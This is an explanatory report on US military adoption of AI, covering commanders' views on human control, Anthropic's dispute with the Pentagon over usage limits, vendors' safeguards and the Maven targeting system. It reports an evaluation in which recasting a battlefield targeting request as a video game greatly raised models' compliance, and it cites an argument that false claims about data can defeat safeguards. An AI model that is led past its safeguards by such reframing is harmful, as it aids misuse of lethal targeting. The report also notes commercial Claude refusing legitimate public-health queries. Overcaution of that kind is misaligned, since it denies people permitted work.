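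Bradley supports the technology, and said in Tampa that he wanted more technically fluent operators, or "geeks with guns". In a written statement to the Senate Armed Services Committee, published by Small Wars Journal, he and Derrick Anderson, the assistant secretary for special operations, presented their forces as a "pathfinder" that speeds up the Pentagon's adoption of disruptive technology. They also called Special Operations Command the only "Joint Force provider" to a Pentagon group that works on autonomous systems for the regional commands. Special operators used AI in Afghanistan in 2020, where a system called Raven Sentry predicted insurgent attacks from satellite images, news reports and social media.

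Other leaders from his command described more routine uses at the same conference. Sgt. Maj. Andrew Krogman, its top enlisted member, saw AI taking over administrative tasks so that operators have more time for their missions. Melissa Johnson, who runs acquisition for the command, said AI should reduce "the cognitive workload on mundane tasks". She said its purpose was to enhance operators' judgment, not replace it.

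When AP asked the Pentagon about Bradley's remarks, an official said anonymously that the department was working on "functional battlefield tools" that would help troops come up with and identify targets faster, which would speed up strikes. The official didn't dispute anything Bradley had said, but the reply, as reported, left out his conditions. Krogman and Johnson were mostly talking about different software, so their remarks give little evidence of how either would want a targeting tool to work.

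### Other serving leaders

During the war with Iran, Adm. Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command, said in a video posted on March 11, 2026, that "advanced AI tools" were sifting through vast amounts of data in seconds and helping leaders make smarter decisions faster. Newsday (2026) quotes him as saying that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot" and when.

Cooper's assurance covers one step in the kill chain. A person can make the final decision on every target and still depend on software to select the potential targets. White and Schogol cite a Los Angeles Times report on an Israeli AI-powered targeting system that tracked a 62-year-old man in Lebanon who had once fought for Hezbollah but now had an administrative role, rebuilding a village. Human operators oversaw the drone strike that killed him outside his family home. Whether he was a lawful target depends on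 what he was still doing for the group, and human oversight doesn't resolve that question unless someone investigates it.

Gen. Ronald Clark, the commander of US Army Pacific, has talked mainly about getting people to use AI. Every commander's update in his headquarters starts with a "data minute", in which staff explore uses for generative AI or AI agents. Siegel, who reported this for the defence site Warrior Maven, says the Army wants to speed up AI adoption while keeping human judgment first, and describes this as the prevailing view in the Pentagon. She quotes nothing from Clark about oversight, however, so her report is better evidence of his enthusiasm for AI than of his caution about it.

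Two three-star officers take positions in between. Lt. Gen. Conley testified that his intelligence bots had worked. Lt. Gen. Eubank of Army Cyber Command expects to loosen human approval of his AI agents, while Bradley and Cooper both said "always" when discussing human approval.

### Why a commander would be careful

Bradley said machines "can't be held accountable." In the US military, a commander who orders a strike answers for it, and a court-martial can try an officer but not software. White and Schogol point out that, for the same reason, IBM told its engineers in 1979 that a computer should never make a management decision.

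Bradley tied accountability to the law of armed conflict. He said that whoever decides to use lethal force must be confident that it will comply with the principles of distinction, proportionality and humanity. Distinction means attacking fighters and military objects and sparing civilians. Proportionality rules out an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military gain, and humanity forbids unnecessary suffering. A commander has to make these judgments before the weapon strikes, and can't make them without knowing roughly how the weapon will behave, so a system's reliability is partly a legal matter. Directive 3000.09 similarly requires an autonomous weapon to complete an engagement as its commander and operator intended, or to pause and seek human input.

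Accountability could also make people defer to a machine. Siegel cites Eric Jensen, a former special counsel to the Pentagon's general counsel, who asks when people should be held accountable for wrongly overriding one. If an officer stops an automatic defence from firing at what looks like an airliner but is a missile, the officer will have to explain overruling a system that was right. Jensen thinks people may hesitate to override a machine because they trust its information more than their own. He also expects that a state would take humans out of the loop if its survival depended on it, so any commander would find it hard to honour a promise to always keep them in.

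The second professional reason is that errors can defeat the mission. Helen Toner told AP that commanders want to be able to use lethal force at scale and also to avoid friendly fire, civilian casualties and misidentified targets. If software mistakes a fuel truck for a mobile missile launcher, for example, a faster kill chain only makes the mistaken strike happen sooner. The strike still uses up a weapon, may kill the driver, and leaves the launcher able to fire.

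War also produces situations that nobody has data on. Bradley warned that no algorithm perfectly models a "black swan", a rare and unexpected event. An enemy has good reason to create such events, for example by disguising its vehicles or changing how it moves them. This argument also applies to human analysts, and Bradley didn't say that people would do better. He concluded that troops with advanced tools should "remain humble".

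Toner thinks the public often underestimates how cautiously the US military approaches new technology. She offered no survey to support this impression, but it fits what Bradley and Cooper said. She also argues persuasively that the military has an incentive to be cautious, because the people who ask for a weapon are often the people it could hit by mistake. But incentives could also weaken that caution. Hegseth's January memo rewards fast and heavy use, so an officer who holds a tool back for more trials would have to justify the delay more than before. Most AI tools are also used further from the battlefield than a rifle is. A staff officer in Virginia who puts a bad summary into a targeting file probably won't be near the strike.

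### The former officials' court brief

In March 2026, days after Anthropic sued over its designation as a supply chain risk, 22 former senior military officials filed an amicus brief, a filing from outsiders who want to inform a court's decision. They included former secretaries of the Army, Navy and Air Force and a former head of the Coast Guard. Among the 22, Newsday names Michael Hayden, a retired Air Force general who once directed the CIA, and Thad Allen, the retired Coast Guard admiral who led the government's response to Hurricane Katrina.

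The officials' main argument was about the rule of law. They accused civilian leaders of misusing national security powers as "retribution against a private company that has displeased the leadership". Lima-Strong and Hendrix (2026), in *Breaking Down Amicus Briefs in Anthropic's Fight with the Pentagon*, quote their view that government actions without a legal foundation weaken a military. The officials called the designation of an American company unprecedented and said it seemed disconnected from the purposes of the law behind it.

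They also argued that the designation would harm readiness. Much of the military already relied on the technology, they said, so the "sudden uncertainty" could disrupt planning and put soldiers at risk during ongoing operations. (The brief didn't mention the war with Iran, which had begun shortly after Hegseth announced the punishment.) They added that technology companies would become less willing to work with the Pentagon, so troops would eventually go without the latest and most effective equipment.

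In the brief, "operational safety" means the safety of troops who might lose good technology. Hegseth also argues that troops suffer when they go without it. Both sides agree that the military needs the best AI, but they disagree about whether Hegseth's treatment of Anthropic helps the military get it.

The argument about immediate disruption had some merit in March, because until shortly before then Anthropic was the only leading model maker approved for classified networks. The Pentagon reduced the disruption by requiring the company to keep providing Claude for up to six months, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The prediction about other companies looks weaker so far, since OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon, and Google and SpaceX have also supplied models. But companies that avoid Pentagon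 work don't usually announce it, so the officials could still be right about smaller firms or future contracts.

The brief acknowledged that the dispute began with a disagreement over safeguards, MeriTalk reported. But Lima-Strong and Hendrix's summary of the brief includes no argument about whether Anthropic's limits were right or whether frontier models are reliable enough to choose targets. Among Anthropic's other supporters, nearly 50 employees of Google and OpenAI told the same court that today's best AI systems can't safely handle fully autonomous lethal targeting, and Microsoft said AI should not start a war without human control. The 22 officials' brief doesn't show that they endorse either claim.

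The group filed again in the federal appeals court in Washington on March 12. A fuller brief followed on April 22, which the docket listed under the former service secretaries but not the retired officers. MLex's *Former US military secretaries say designating Anthropic risk weakens military* (2026) also attributes that brief only to the secretaries. The brief added that the designation undermines public confidence that the law governs the military. The court upheld the designation in September.

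Neither the docket nor MLex explains the change of names, and it may mean nothing. But retired officers have reason to be careful, because the Pentagon has tried to punish Senator Mark Kelly, a retired Navy captain, for public statements. A lower court blocked the attempt. States United Democracy Center's *Former Service Secretaries, Retired Senior Military Leaders, Veterans Group Urge Court* describes a brief supporting Kelly, in which 73 former secretaries and retired leaders and a veterans' group warned that such punishment would silence veterans. Kelly's case isn't about AI, but it makes criticising the secretary on any subject riskier.

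Hayden and Donald Arthur, a retired Navy vice admiral, signed a letter that called the designation a "dangerous precedent", according to Gizmodo. Some objectors also wanted Congress to settle the questions behind the dispute. A letter from defence and AI leaders, published by the Foundation for American Innovation, asks for existing protections against mass domestic surveillance to be written into law.

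Leon Panetta, a former defense secretary and CIA director, filed a separate brief with the Institute for Security and Technology in April. In October he joined other former national security officials in asking the full appeals court to rehear the case. Foretek (2026) reports the argument that Anthropic's position strengthens America's lead in AI. Hegseth, who wants to exclude the company, often cites that lead as a reason for speed.

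### How deep the division runs

The public record consists only of a panel answer, a wartime video, some remarks about headquarters routine and a few conference comments, and reporters chose what to quote from most of these. Serving officers rarely contradict a defense secretary in public because they owe obedience to civilian leaders and normally give their advice in private. Their silence about the January memo therefore doesn't show that they agree with it, nor does careful wording from Bradley show that he is signaling an objection.

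On whether to adopt AI, there is no visible split. Bradley, Cooper and Clark all want it.

Bradley and Michael differ mostly in emphasis over human control. Bradley could agree with Michael that the right level of autonomy depends on the risk. Taken literally, Bradley's "always" would forbid the automatic missile and drone defences that Michael argues for, but he was answering a question about finding targets for special operations troops and may not have had missile defence in mind.

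The two sides seem furthest apart on testing. Bradley said current trials and standards would remain. In his memo, Hegseth seems to treat testing rules as possible "blockers", which his Barrier Removal Board could waive. The board could satisfy both men by removing only duplicate paperwork. But if it waived a trial that a commander wanted before using a targeting tool, the commander would have to accept the tool, refuse to use it or argue with the Pentagon's civilian leaders, most likely in private.

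The serving leaders haven't taken Anthropic's side on vendors' limits. Accounts of Bradley's Tampa remarks don't have him mentioning the company or usage policies, although the appeals court heard arguments in its case that same day. The safeguards he asked for were tests, a human decision and the law of war, none of which requires a vendor's consent.

The former officials are in much sharper conflict with Hegseth, whom they accused of abusing his power, but their dispute is over how he punished a supplier. A new secretary could satisfy most of their requests by withdrawing the designation, without adding tests or human checks to any system the military uses.

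## Why some AI companies limit military use

Anthropic lost its Pentagon contract after insisting on two of its own limits on military use. Its main rivals accepted terms that give the Pentagon more freedom, though OpenAI says it kept nearly the same limits in other ways.

### Anthropic's two limits

US intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers. In her August 2026 *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out facts that neither side disputed. As of January 2026, the usage policy for the Pentagon's work allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but it had always prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous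 warfare".

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, and the Pentagon told Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Amodei and Michael then argued by email for three months. The emails came out in court, and Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic*, concludes from them that the real dispute was over these limits, not access to Claude.

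In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei gave a separate reason for each limit, and for weapons the reason was reliability. He wrote that frontier models are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons" and that Anthropic would not knowingly supply a product that endangers American troops or civilians. But he also called the partly autonomous weapons in Ukraine vital and said fully autonomous ones may prove critical to national defence. According to Amodei, Anthropic offered to work with the Pentagon to make the models more reliable, but the Pentagon did not accept.

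For surveillance, his main reason is that the law hasn't caught up with what AI can do. The government can buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record may reveal little, but AI can combine them into a picture of anyone's life, automatically and for millions of people. In the past, a state could collect far more than it could read. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic’s Founders Slipped A Chilling Warning Into Their IPO Letter* (2026) cites East Germany's secret police, who kept files on a third of the population but never had enough officers to read them.

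The Pentagon uses purchased data. In 2021 its Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Ron Wyden that analysts had searched Americans' phone locations without a warrant in five investigations over two and a half years. That is far short of mass surveillance, but it shows that officials considered the method legal. Amodei also worried that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

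Both reasons allow Anthropic to change its position. Better models and proper oversight would remove its objection to autonomous weapons. If Congress banned mass surveillance with purchased data, "any lawful use" would exclude it, and Anthropic would have little need for its own limit. But the gap in the law is only part of Amodei's reason. He also calls such surveillance incompatible with democratic values, so he would presumably still refuse if Congress expressly authorised it.

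Michael said on CNBC in November that Anthropic's terms forbid "battlefield management applications" and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). These limits are much wider than the ones Amodei described in February. But NDTV's *AI Models Now Pick Military Targets, Claude Among Most Willing* reports that on October 8 Anthropic announced rules against using Claude to build software for targeting, fire control or engagement. The Pentagon's version of the policy has been looser than the commercial one, so Michael and Amodei may have been describing different documents.

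### Three layers of protection

Anthropic protects the commercial version of Claude in three ways. Lin's account shows how much less of this protection Claude Gov has.

| Layer | Commercial Claude | Claude Gov |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions, and it refuses some requests | Anthropic tailors the model to national security work |
| Real-time safeguards | Software detects activity that Anthropic considers harmful and can sometimes intervene | Software only records risk scores, which Anthropic can't see |
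| Usage policy | Users agree not to use Claude for listed purposes | A shorter list, which Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing |

In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had to work with the government and other companies to fix the problem. A disease agency has good reason to ask about dangerous pathogens, but someone planning an attack might ask the same questions. A model sold to the public has to allow for both, which is why a government agency might want a special version.

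On Claude Gov, the two limits depend mostly on the contract. Anthropic can't see the Pentagon's prompts, and it can't change a model or shut it down once the model is running on the Pentagon's systems.

The other two layers don't reliably prevent military targeting in the commercial models either. In November 2026 Geby Jaff and Anthony Ozerov of Vals AI, an evaluation firm, showed leading models computer-generated battlefield images and asked them to draw boxes around military targets. Most models did so, and no filter blocked a response in their tests. Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5 complied 36% of the time when given a plain request and 82% of the time when told the exercise was a video game. Anthropic called the findings "not acceptable" and said it was adding safeguards. Drawing boxes on an image is much less than running a weapon, but the test shows how easily a false description can get past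 a model's training.

### The terms other companies accepted

On May 1 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to put their technology on classified networks for "lawful operational use". The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists OpenAI, Google, SpaceX and Microsoft among them, but gives no contract language. In July Senator Elizabeth Warren asked Hegseth for the full terms and whether all eight companies had accepted the same ones, and complained that the Pentagon had given Congress no details (Warren, 2026). *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of contract documents, many of them heavily redacted, that The Intercept obtained by suing. Any comparison of the agreements therefore has to rely on a few published or leaked clauses and the companies' own statements.

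| Company | Permitted use | Known limits in the contract | Control of the safety settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "All lawful purposes" | No independent direction of autonomous weapons where law or policy requires human control; no intentional domestic surveillance | OpenAI keeps "full discretion" |
| Google | "Any lawful government purpose" | Not intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight | Google must help change them at the government's request |
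| xAI, now part of SpaceX | All lawful uses | None public | xAI removed some restrictions for GenAI.mil |
| Microsoft | "Lawful operational use" | None public | Not public |

OpenAI has published the most on this subject. Altman told his staff in February that he shared Anthropic's red lines, according to Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026). He wanted a contract that allowed every use except those that were unlawful or "unsuited to cloud deployments", such as domestic surveillance and autonomous offensive weapons. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) prohibits using the company's technology for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons, or for high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scoring. OpenAI repeated these three red lines in a set of principles in July, adding that companies should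 help inform such decisions, "not make them alone".

Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports those principles and OpenAI's support for legislation on the highest-risk military uses of AI.

The contract is narrower than the red line on weapons. It bars the Pentagon from using OpenAI's models to independently direct autonomous weapons only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Since Directive 3000.09 allows fully autonomous weapons with senior approval, the clause alone seems to allow them too. OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies as they stand today, so Hegseth couldn't loosen it by rewriting the directive, but this only preserves the directive's 2023 rules.

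OpenAI strengthened the contract's surveillance limits within days. Its staff had said the deal barred analyzing bulk data on Americans, but couldn't point to a clause that did so when asked, according to Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage*. On March 2 the company announced new language against "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of Americans, including with purchased data. It also said intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a new agreement to use its services.

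OpenAI relies on technical controls and its own staff as well as the contract. Its "safety stack" includes classifiers, programs that flag prohibited requests, which the company runs and can update itself. OpenAI engineers and safety researchers with security clearances also work alongside the government. The company supplies its models only through the cloud, and argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the weapon itself. That is true of a drone that has lost its data link, but a drone with a working link could receive its targets from a model in a data centre.

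The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports that the Pentagon asked OpenAI for a special version of its AI with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says it does not provide models with the "guardrails off", but a model could have guardrails and still refuse very rarely.

Google conceded more control in its contract, which gives it no right to "veto lawful government operational decision-making", Tom's Hardware reports. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, publicly called the limits "aspirational language with no legal restrictions", according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). He seems right about the wording, since "should not be used for" is weaker than "may not be used for". Google said it was proud to support national security as part of a "broad consortium"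 of companies, according to the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026). It has still declined some weapons work. In February, it left a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review.

Much less is known about the other two. Semafor's *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* reports that xAI and Google removed some restrictions from their models when they joined GenAI.mil, while OpenAI kept ChatGPT's standard ones. Microsoft accepted the lawful-use terms less than two months after filing its brief supporting Anthropic, so it may share some of Anthropic's concerns without wanting to enforce them through its own contract.

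### Amodei's "safety theater" memo

Hours after OpenAI's deal became public, Amodei wrote to his staff that safeguards of this kind were "maybe 20% real and 80% safety theater", according to a leaked memo quoted at length in The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal as "safety theater"*. He argued on technical grounds that a model can't tell whether a human is in the loop, or whether the data it is given comes from Americans or foreigners. If an analyst uploads the phone records of people in Ohio and says they belong to suspects abroad, the model may have no way to check. The Vals AI test later gave this argument some support, because a false story about a video game overcame many refusals.

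OpenAI's best answer is that it relies on engineers with security clearances as well as the model. An engineer who can see how the Pentagon uses the system might notice what a classifier misses. This safeguard depends heavily on how much the engineers can see, and in early March OpenAI's national security policy lead said the terms of the safeguards were "still being negotiated".

OpenAI criticized its rivals, saying that other labs had reduced their technical safeguards and relied mainly on usage policies. This description fits Claude Gov fairly well. Anthropic wanted firmer contract wording but had little means of checking compliance, while OpenAI accepted looser wording and kept more technical control. Neither company has shown publicly that its approach would stop a determined user on a classified network.

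Amodei also said that near the end of the talks the Pentagon offered to accept Anthropic's terms if the company deleted a phrase about the "analysis of bulk acquired data". He found this suspicious because the phrase described the use he feared most. Days later, though, the Pentagon agreed to OpenAI's language on purchased data. It may have done so because that language included words such as "deliberate" and "intentionally", which lawyers told the Financial Times could still permit incidental surveillance. Amodei had also accused Altman of lying, and some people who had sympathised with Anthropic criticised Amodei for the memo. He apologised after it leaked, Fortune (2026) reported.

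### Protests by employees

More than 580 Google employees signed a letter urging their chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse the classified deal. According to The Next Web, Google confirmed the deal a day later. In 2018 staff protests had helped persuade Google to leave Project Maven, the Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. This time managers told staff that the company "proudly" works with the military. Fortune points out that Google could now say its competitors had accepted similar terms, and that refusing them carried legal and business risks. Anthropic's punishment had made those risks obvious.

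OpenAI's employees had more success. The company added its surveillance language after a backlash from staff and the public, and Altman admitted that the original deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy". In Anthropic's court case, 38 employees of major AI companies argued that the government's actions would discourage professional debate among the people who best understand the technology. Protests and court briefs show that the concern extends beyond Anthropic, but they don't show how many AI workers share it.

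### Arguments for and against vendor limits

Hegseth objects to vendor limits mainly on democratic grounds. When he announced Anthropic's punishment, he accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations and said such decisions did not belong to "unelected tech executives". But a refusal to sell isn't really a veto if the buyer can go elsewhere. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers, and by May the Pentagon had agreements with eight other companies. The objection was stronger early in the year, when the military depended heavily on Claude, and it would be strong again if every capable vendor set the same limits.

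Anthropic's limit on weapons is easier to defend against this objection than its limit on surveillance, because the maker of a model knows a lot about how it fails. In a January email, Amodei said his proposals came from "our understanding of how these particular models behave", not from second-guessing the military. But an AI company has no special expertise in what privacy law should allow. Warren argues that lawfulness is too weak a standard, because no law prohibits the Pentagon from using lethal autonomous weapons and the Pentagon regularly buys data about Americans. That is a good reason for Congress to act, but it doesn't give a company authority to write the missing law. A company hardly needs such authority, though, to decline work it thinks is wrong.

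Michael's fear that a model could stop in the middle of an operation also appears in the memo that justified the designation, where he warned that Anthropic might endanger troops by disabling Claude or changing its behaviour during combat. Lin found that Anthropic had no way to do this, and the government produced no evidence that it could. A model might still refuse a request because of its training, as commercial Claude did at the disease agency. The Pentagon tests each new version of Claude with prompts that resemble real tasks, so it can look for such refusals before it deploys a model. Testing will miss some because war produces requests that nobody thought to try.

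Michael also told the court that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. If they did propose this for emergencies, he had good reason to object, since an urgent military decision would then depend on a company's approval. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought control over operations beyond its usage policy. In September, however, the federal appeals court in Washington accepted the Pentagon's argument that Anthropic's restrictions could compromise operations, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*.

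This worry seems to apply more to OpenAI than to Anthropic, because OpenAI runs its own safety software and can update it while the Pentagon is using the model. Since June, NSPM-11 has called for government approval of material changes, so OpenAI may have less discretion now than it described in February.

In March, Semafor quoted a related objection that a model could carry its maker's "policy bias" into the weapons that contractors design with it. The objection applies to every frontier model, since each developer decides how its model should behave. The government conceded in court that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

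On a classified network, a vendor may never learn that someone has broken its contract limits. It may hear about its model's use from other contractors, but it can't rely on that. Michael complained that an Anthropic executive had asked a software supplier about Claude's use in one operation, though Amodei later confirmed that the company had no objection to that use.

The objection that nobody can enforce these limits is hard to combine with the Pentagon's fear of a shutdown during combat, because an unenforceable clause won't stop an operation. A contract can also influence people who expect no inspection, since Pentagon lawyers and commanders have to consider its terms when they approve a new use. The department would have had little reason to spend months fighting two limits it planned to ignore.

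A vendor's options after a breach depend on the kind of contract. According to Lawfare, under an "other transaction" agreement, a flexible alternative to an ordinary government contract, the two sides largely negotiate the limits and the dispute procedure themselves. OpenAI says it could end its contract if the government broke the terms. The threat of termination might deter a breach, but ending the contract would come too late to help anyone already harmed by one.

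## What AI has done in targeting so far

Most public evidence about AI in US targeting concerns the Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven. The Pentagon began that project in 2017 because its drones filmed far more than people could watch. Stanley (2026) recalled in his *Written Statement for the Record* to a House subcommittee that analysts typically spent sixteen-hour days searching drone video for small anomalies. The software now covers nearly the whole kill chain. Terrill (2026) reports in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* that the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands, including the reserves, in October 2026.

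### How a target moves through Maven

The fullest public account is CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, which draws on Pentagon demonstrations, unpublished Palantir documents and Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) adds the staff work that happens around the software. For a suspected mobile missile launcher, the steps would run roughly like this:

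1. Data feeds: Maven puts satellite images, drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents on one map. Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024.
2. Detection: computer vision, which is software trained to recognise objects in images, draws a yellow box around the possible launcher. An analyst checks the label.
3. Nomination: a person selects the detection and puts it forward as a target. Many targets never go through step 2, because intelligence staff build databases of thousands of possible targets, along with "no strike" lists of buildings such as schools.
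4. Matching: an algorithm ranks the aircraft or other forces that could make the strike by distance, time and fuel. A specialist called a weaponeer matches the target with an available munition.
5. Review: a lawyer advises the commander on the consequences of the strike, and the commander approves or refuses it.
6. Strike: a user sends the order from the same screen, and a crew carries it out.
7. Assessment: drones and satellites film the result, and analysts judge whether the launcher is destroyed.

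The demonstrations that CSIS describes go straight from choosing an aircraft to ordering the strike, so they show little of step 5. According to the Brennan Center, the Pentagon is reportedly even using AI to evaluate whether a strike is legal. If so, software now contributes to advice that commanders used to get only from their lawyers.

Computer vision has the most clearly defined role. The Army's algorithms can find missile launchers, towed artillery, radars and ships in satellite images, and everyone on the staff sees the results in real time, according to the Field Artillery Association's *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment*. But much of the time Maven saves may be in the first step, gathering data. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who was Project Maven's founding director, said analysts once spent 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it.

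Language models are used in several steps of targeting. A user can ask in ordinary English what is happening in an area and get information and possible courses of action. A former Maven technology chief told Manson that the models can also process thousands of computer-vision detections and find patterns over time, such as a launcher that returns to the same shed every few nights. A Pentagon spokesperson said in Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* that Maven can search libraries of intelligence reports and draft summaries or plans. An anonymous official told Manson that language models make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision.

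### The 18th Airborne Corps study

The best-known staffing figures come from *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a case study for Georgetown's CSET. The 18th Airborne Corps, an Army force that deploys quickly to crises, developed its version of Maven through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. The exercises started with simulations and worked up to units firing live rounds at practice targets. Developers released changes every 90 days, in time for the next exercise.

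Probasco's team interviewed current and former members of the corps, Pentagon intelligence officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, and watched one development exercise. The corps was a partner in the research and shared data from the system. Probasco wanted to learn what it took to build Maven, so most of the study covers leadership, contracts and the involvement of at least 21 technology companies, and only one paragraph gives performance figures.

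She compares the corps' targeting cell, the team that processes targets for a strike, with the cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 Iraq war. The Iraq cell is widely seen as the most efficient in US military history and "benefitted from more than two thousand staff members". The corps showed it could match that cell's performance with roughly 20 people.

Probasco doesn't say how performance was measured, how many targets either cell handled, or how long each target took. The Iraq cell also worked against an enemy that could hide and shoot back, while the corps was in training. Satellites and networks improved a great deal in the 20 years between them, so Maven doesn't account for all of the improvement. The figure of 20 covers only the cell. Palantir's engineers worked beside the soldiers during exercises, and other companies built and updated the algorithms, so some of the labour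 moved to contractors.

Army leaders hope that units can make 1,000 decisions an hour, each to choose or dismiss a target, according to the study. The corps' deputy commander, Brig. Gen. John Cogbill, said in 2024 that the corps could complete a "target pass" in under a minute, C4ISRNET reported. If each pass counts as one decision and takes a full minute, the corps would need about 17 going at once to reach 1,000 an hour. Cogbill gave Maven a "C", according to AFCEA's *18th Airborne Corps’ 'Tricky' AI Journey*.

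Press summaries have overstated the staffing comparison. AP left out that the corps achieved this result in exercises. Tech Brew applied it to the war with Iran, saying AI had "apparently" cut a team of 2,000 analysts to about 20, but Probasco published her study 18 months before that war began.

The study doesn't report how often the algorithms mislabelled an object or how often the cell chose the wrong target, and exercises against practice targets couldn't have measured civilian harm. Gen. Michael Kurilla, who led the corps during the early exercises, judged progress by the efficiency of targeting, which may explain why the study reports efficiency instead. Soldiers noticed when shifting weather made an algorithm perform worse, and operators sometimes switched algorithms off because their accuracy had dropped. Probasco doesn't say how far accuracy fell or how long operators took to act.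 A contractor tested the system continuously, so those figures probably exist.

### The pace of strikes on Iran

The United States began Operation Epic Fury, its air and missile campaign against Iran, on February 28, 2026. Several official counts of the targets struck are public. Defense One's *First 24 hours of Trump's war on Iran, by the numbers* (2026) collects statements by military units, WDEF's *U.S. struck more than 1,250 targets in first 48 hours* reports a Central Command (CENTCOM) fact sheet, and Israel National News quotes CENTCOM's Adm. Brad Cooper. CENTCOM published two later counts in *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet The First 13 Days* (2026) and *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet The First 29 Days* (2026). Klare (2026) cites the last count, a White House figure, in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*.

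| Time since the start | Targets struck | Average per day so far |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | More than 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 48 hours | More than 1,250 | 625 |
| Just under 100 hours | Nearly 2,000 | 480 |
| 13 days | About 6,000 | 460 |
| 29 days | More than 11,000 | 380 |
| 38 days | More than 13,000 | 340 |

Planners had probably prepared most of the first day's targets before the war, so that day's exceptional pace reflects how many strikes the military could launch at once more than how quickly it could find new targets.

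After that, the speed of targeting probably wasn't what held the campaign back. Kurilla, who ran Central Command before Cooper, said the system he built there could handle more than 1,000 targets every 24 hours and had room for more, according to Lyngaas's *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*. Kane and Chaudhry cite a figure of 5,000 in a day from Manson's book. The campaign averaged about a third of Kurilla's figure, and may have run short of aircraft, munitions or targets worth hitting. President Trump reportedly said on March 11 that there was "practically nothing left to target". In September Stanley said the war had shown a need to plan against a 90-day picture of the munitions stock, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026).

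CSIS calls the first day's total a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. That is hard to reconcile with Kane and Chaudhry's comparison, in which the tempo "more than doubled" that of the opening of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If the military managed close to half this pace in 2003 without Maven, the software didn't make a large campaign ten times larger. It could still have made each target much quicker to process, or let fewer people do the work.

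Officials say AI has saved a lot of time. In his March video, Cooper also said that AI tools shorten processes that took hours, and sometimes days, to seconds, according to DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran*. In his testimony, Stanley said Maven and a related data platform had cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds", and had cut the time to synchronise targeting in Cooper's region from weeks to hours. Neither man said which steps he meant. AI could plausibly find a record or flag an object in an image in a few seconds, but getting a lawyer's advice or flying an aircraft to the target takes longer.

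Stanley also told Congress that the two platforms had "enabled" strikes on more than 13,000 targets. That figure covers every target the United States hit in the campaign, including any that people found without AI, so "enabled" may mean little more than that staff managed the strikes in Maven.

According to figures the Pentagon gave Breaking Defense, classified use of Maven rose 89% from one month to the next during the campaign, and daily use of tokens, the small pieces of text that language models process, rose about 45-fold to a peak of roughly 20 billion. Language models were therefore used heavily in the war, but the Pentagon declined to give specific examples of how.

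### What Claude did, and what Grok did

Officials have said very little on the record about which models they used in Iran, and Cooper named none. CBS News' *Anthropic's Claude AI being used in Iran war by U.S. military* reported, citing anonymous sources, that Claude had a part in the opening attack. The Pentagon had not said at that point exactly how it was deploying Claude. Emil Michael came closest to official confirmation when he said the Pentagon had been "single-threaded on one vendor" for AI in classified systems. That vendor was Anthropic, and CSIS says Claude had supplied Maven's language-model features up to then.

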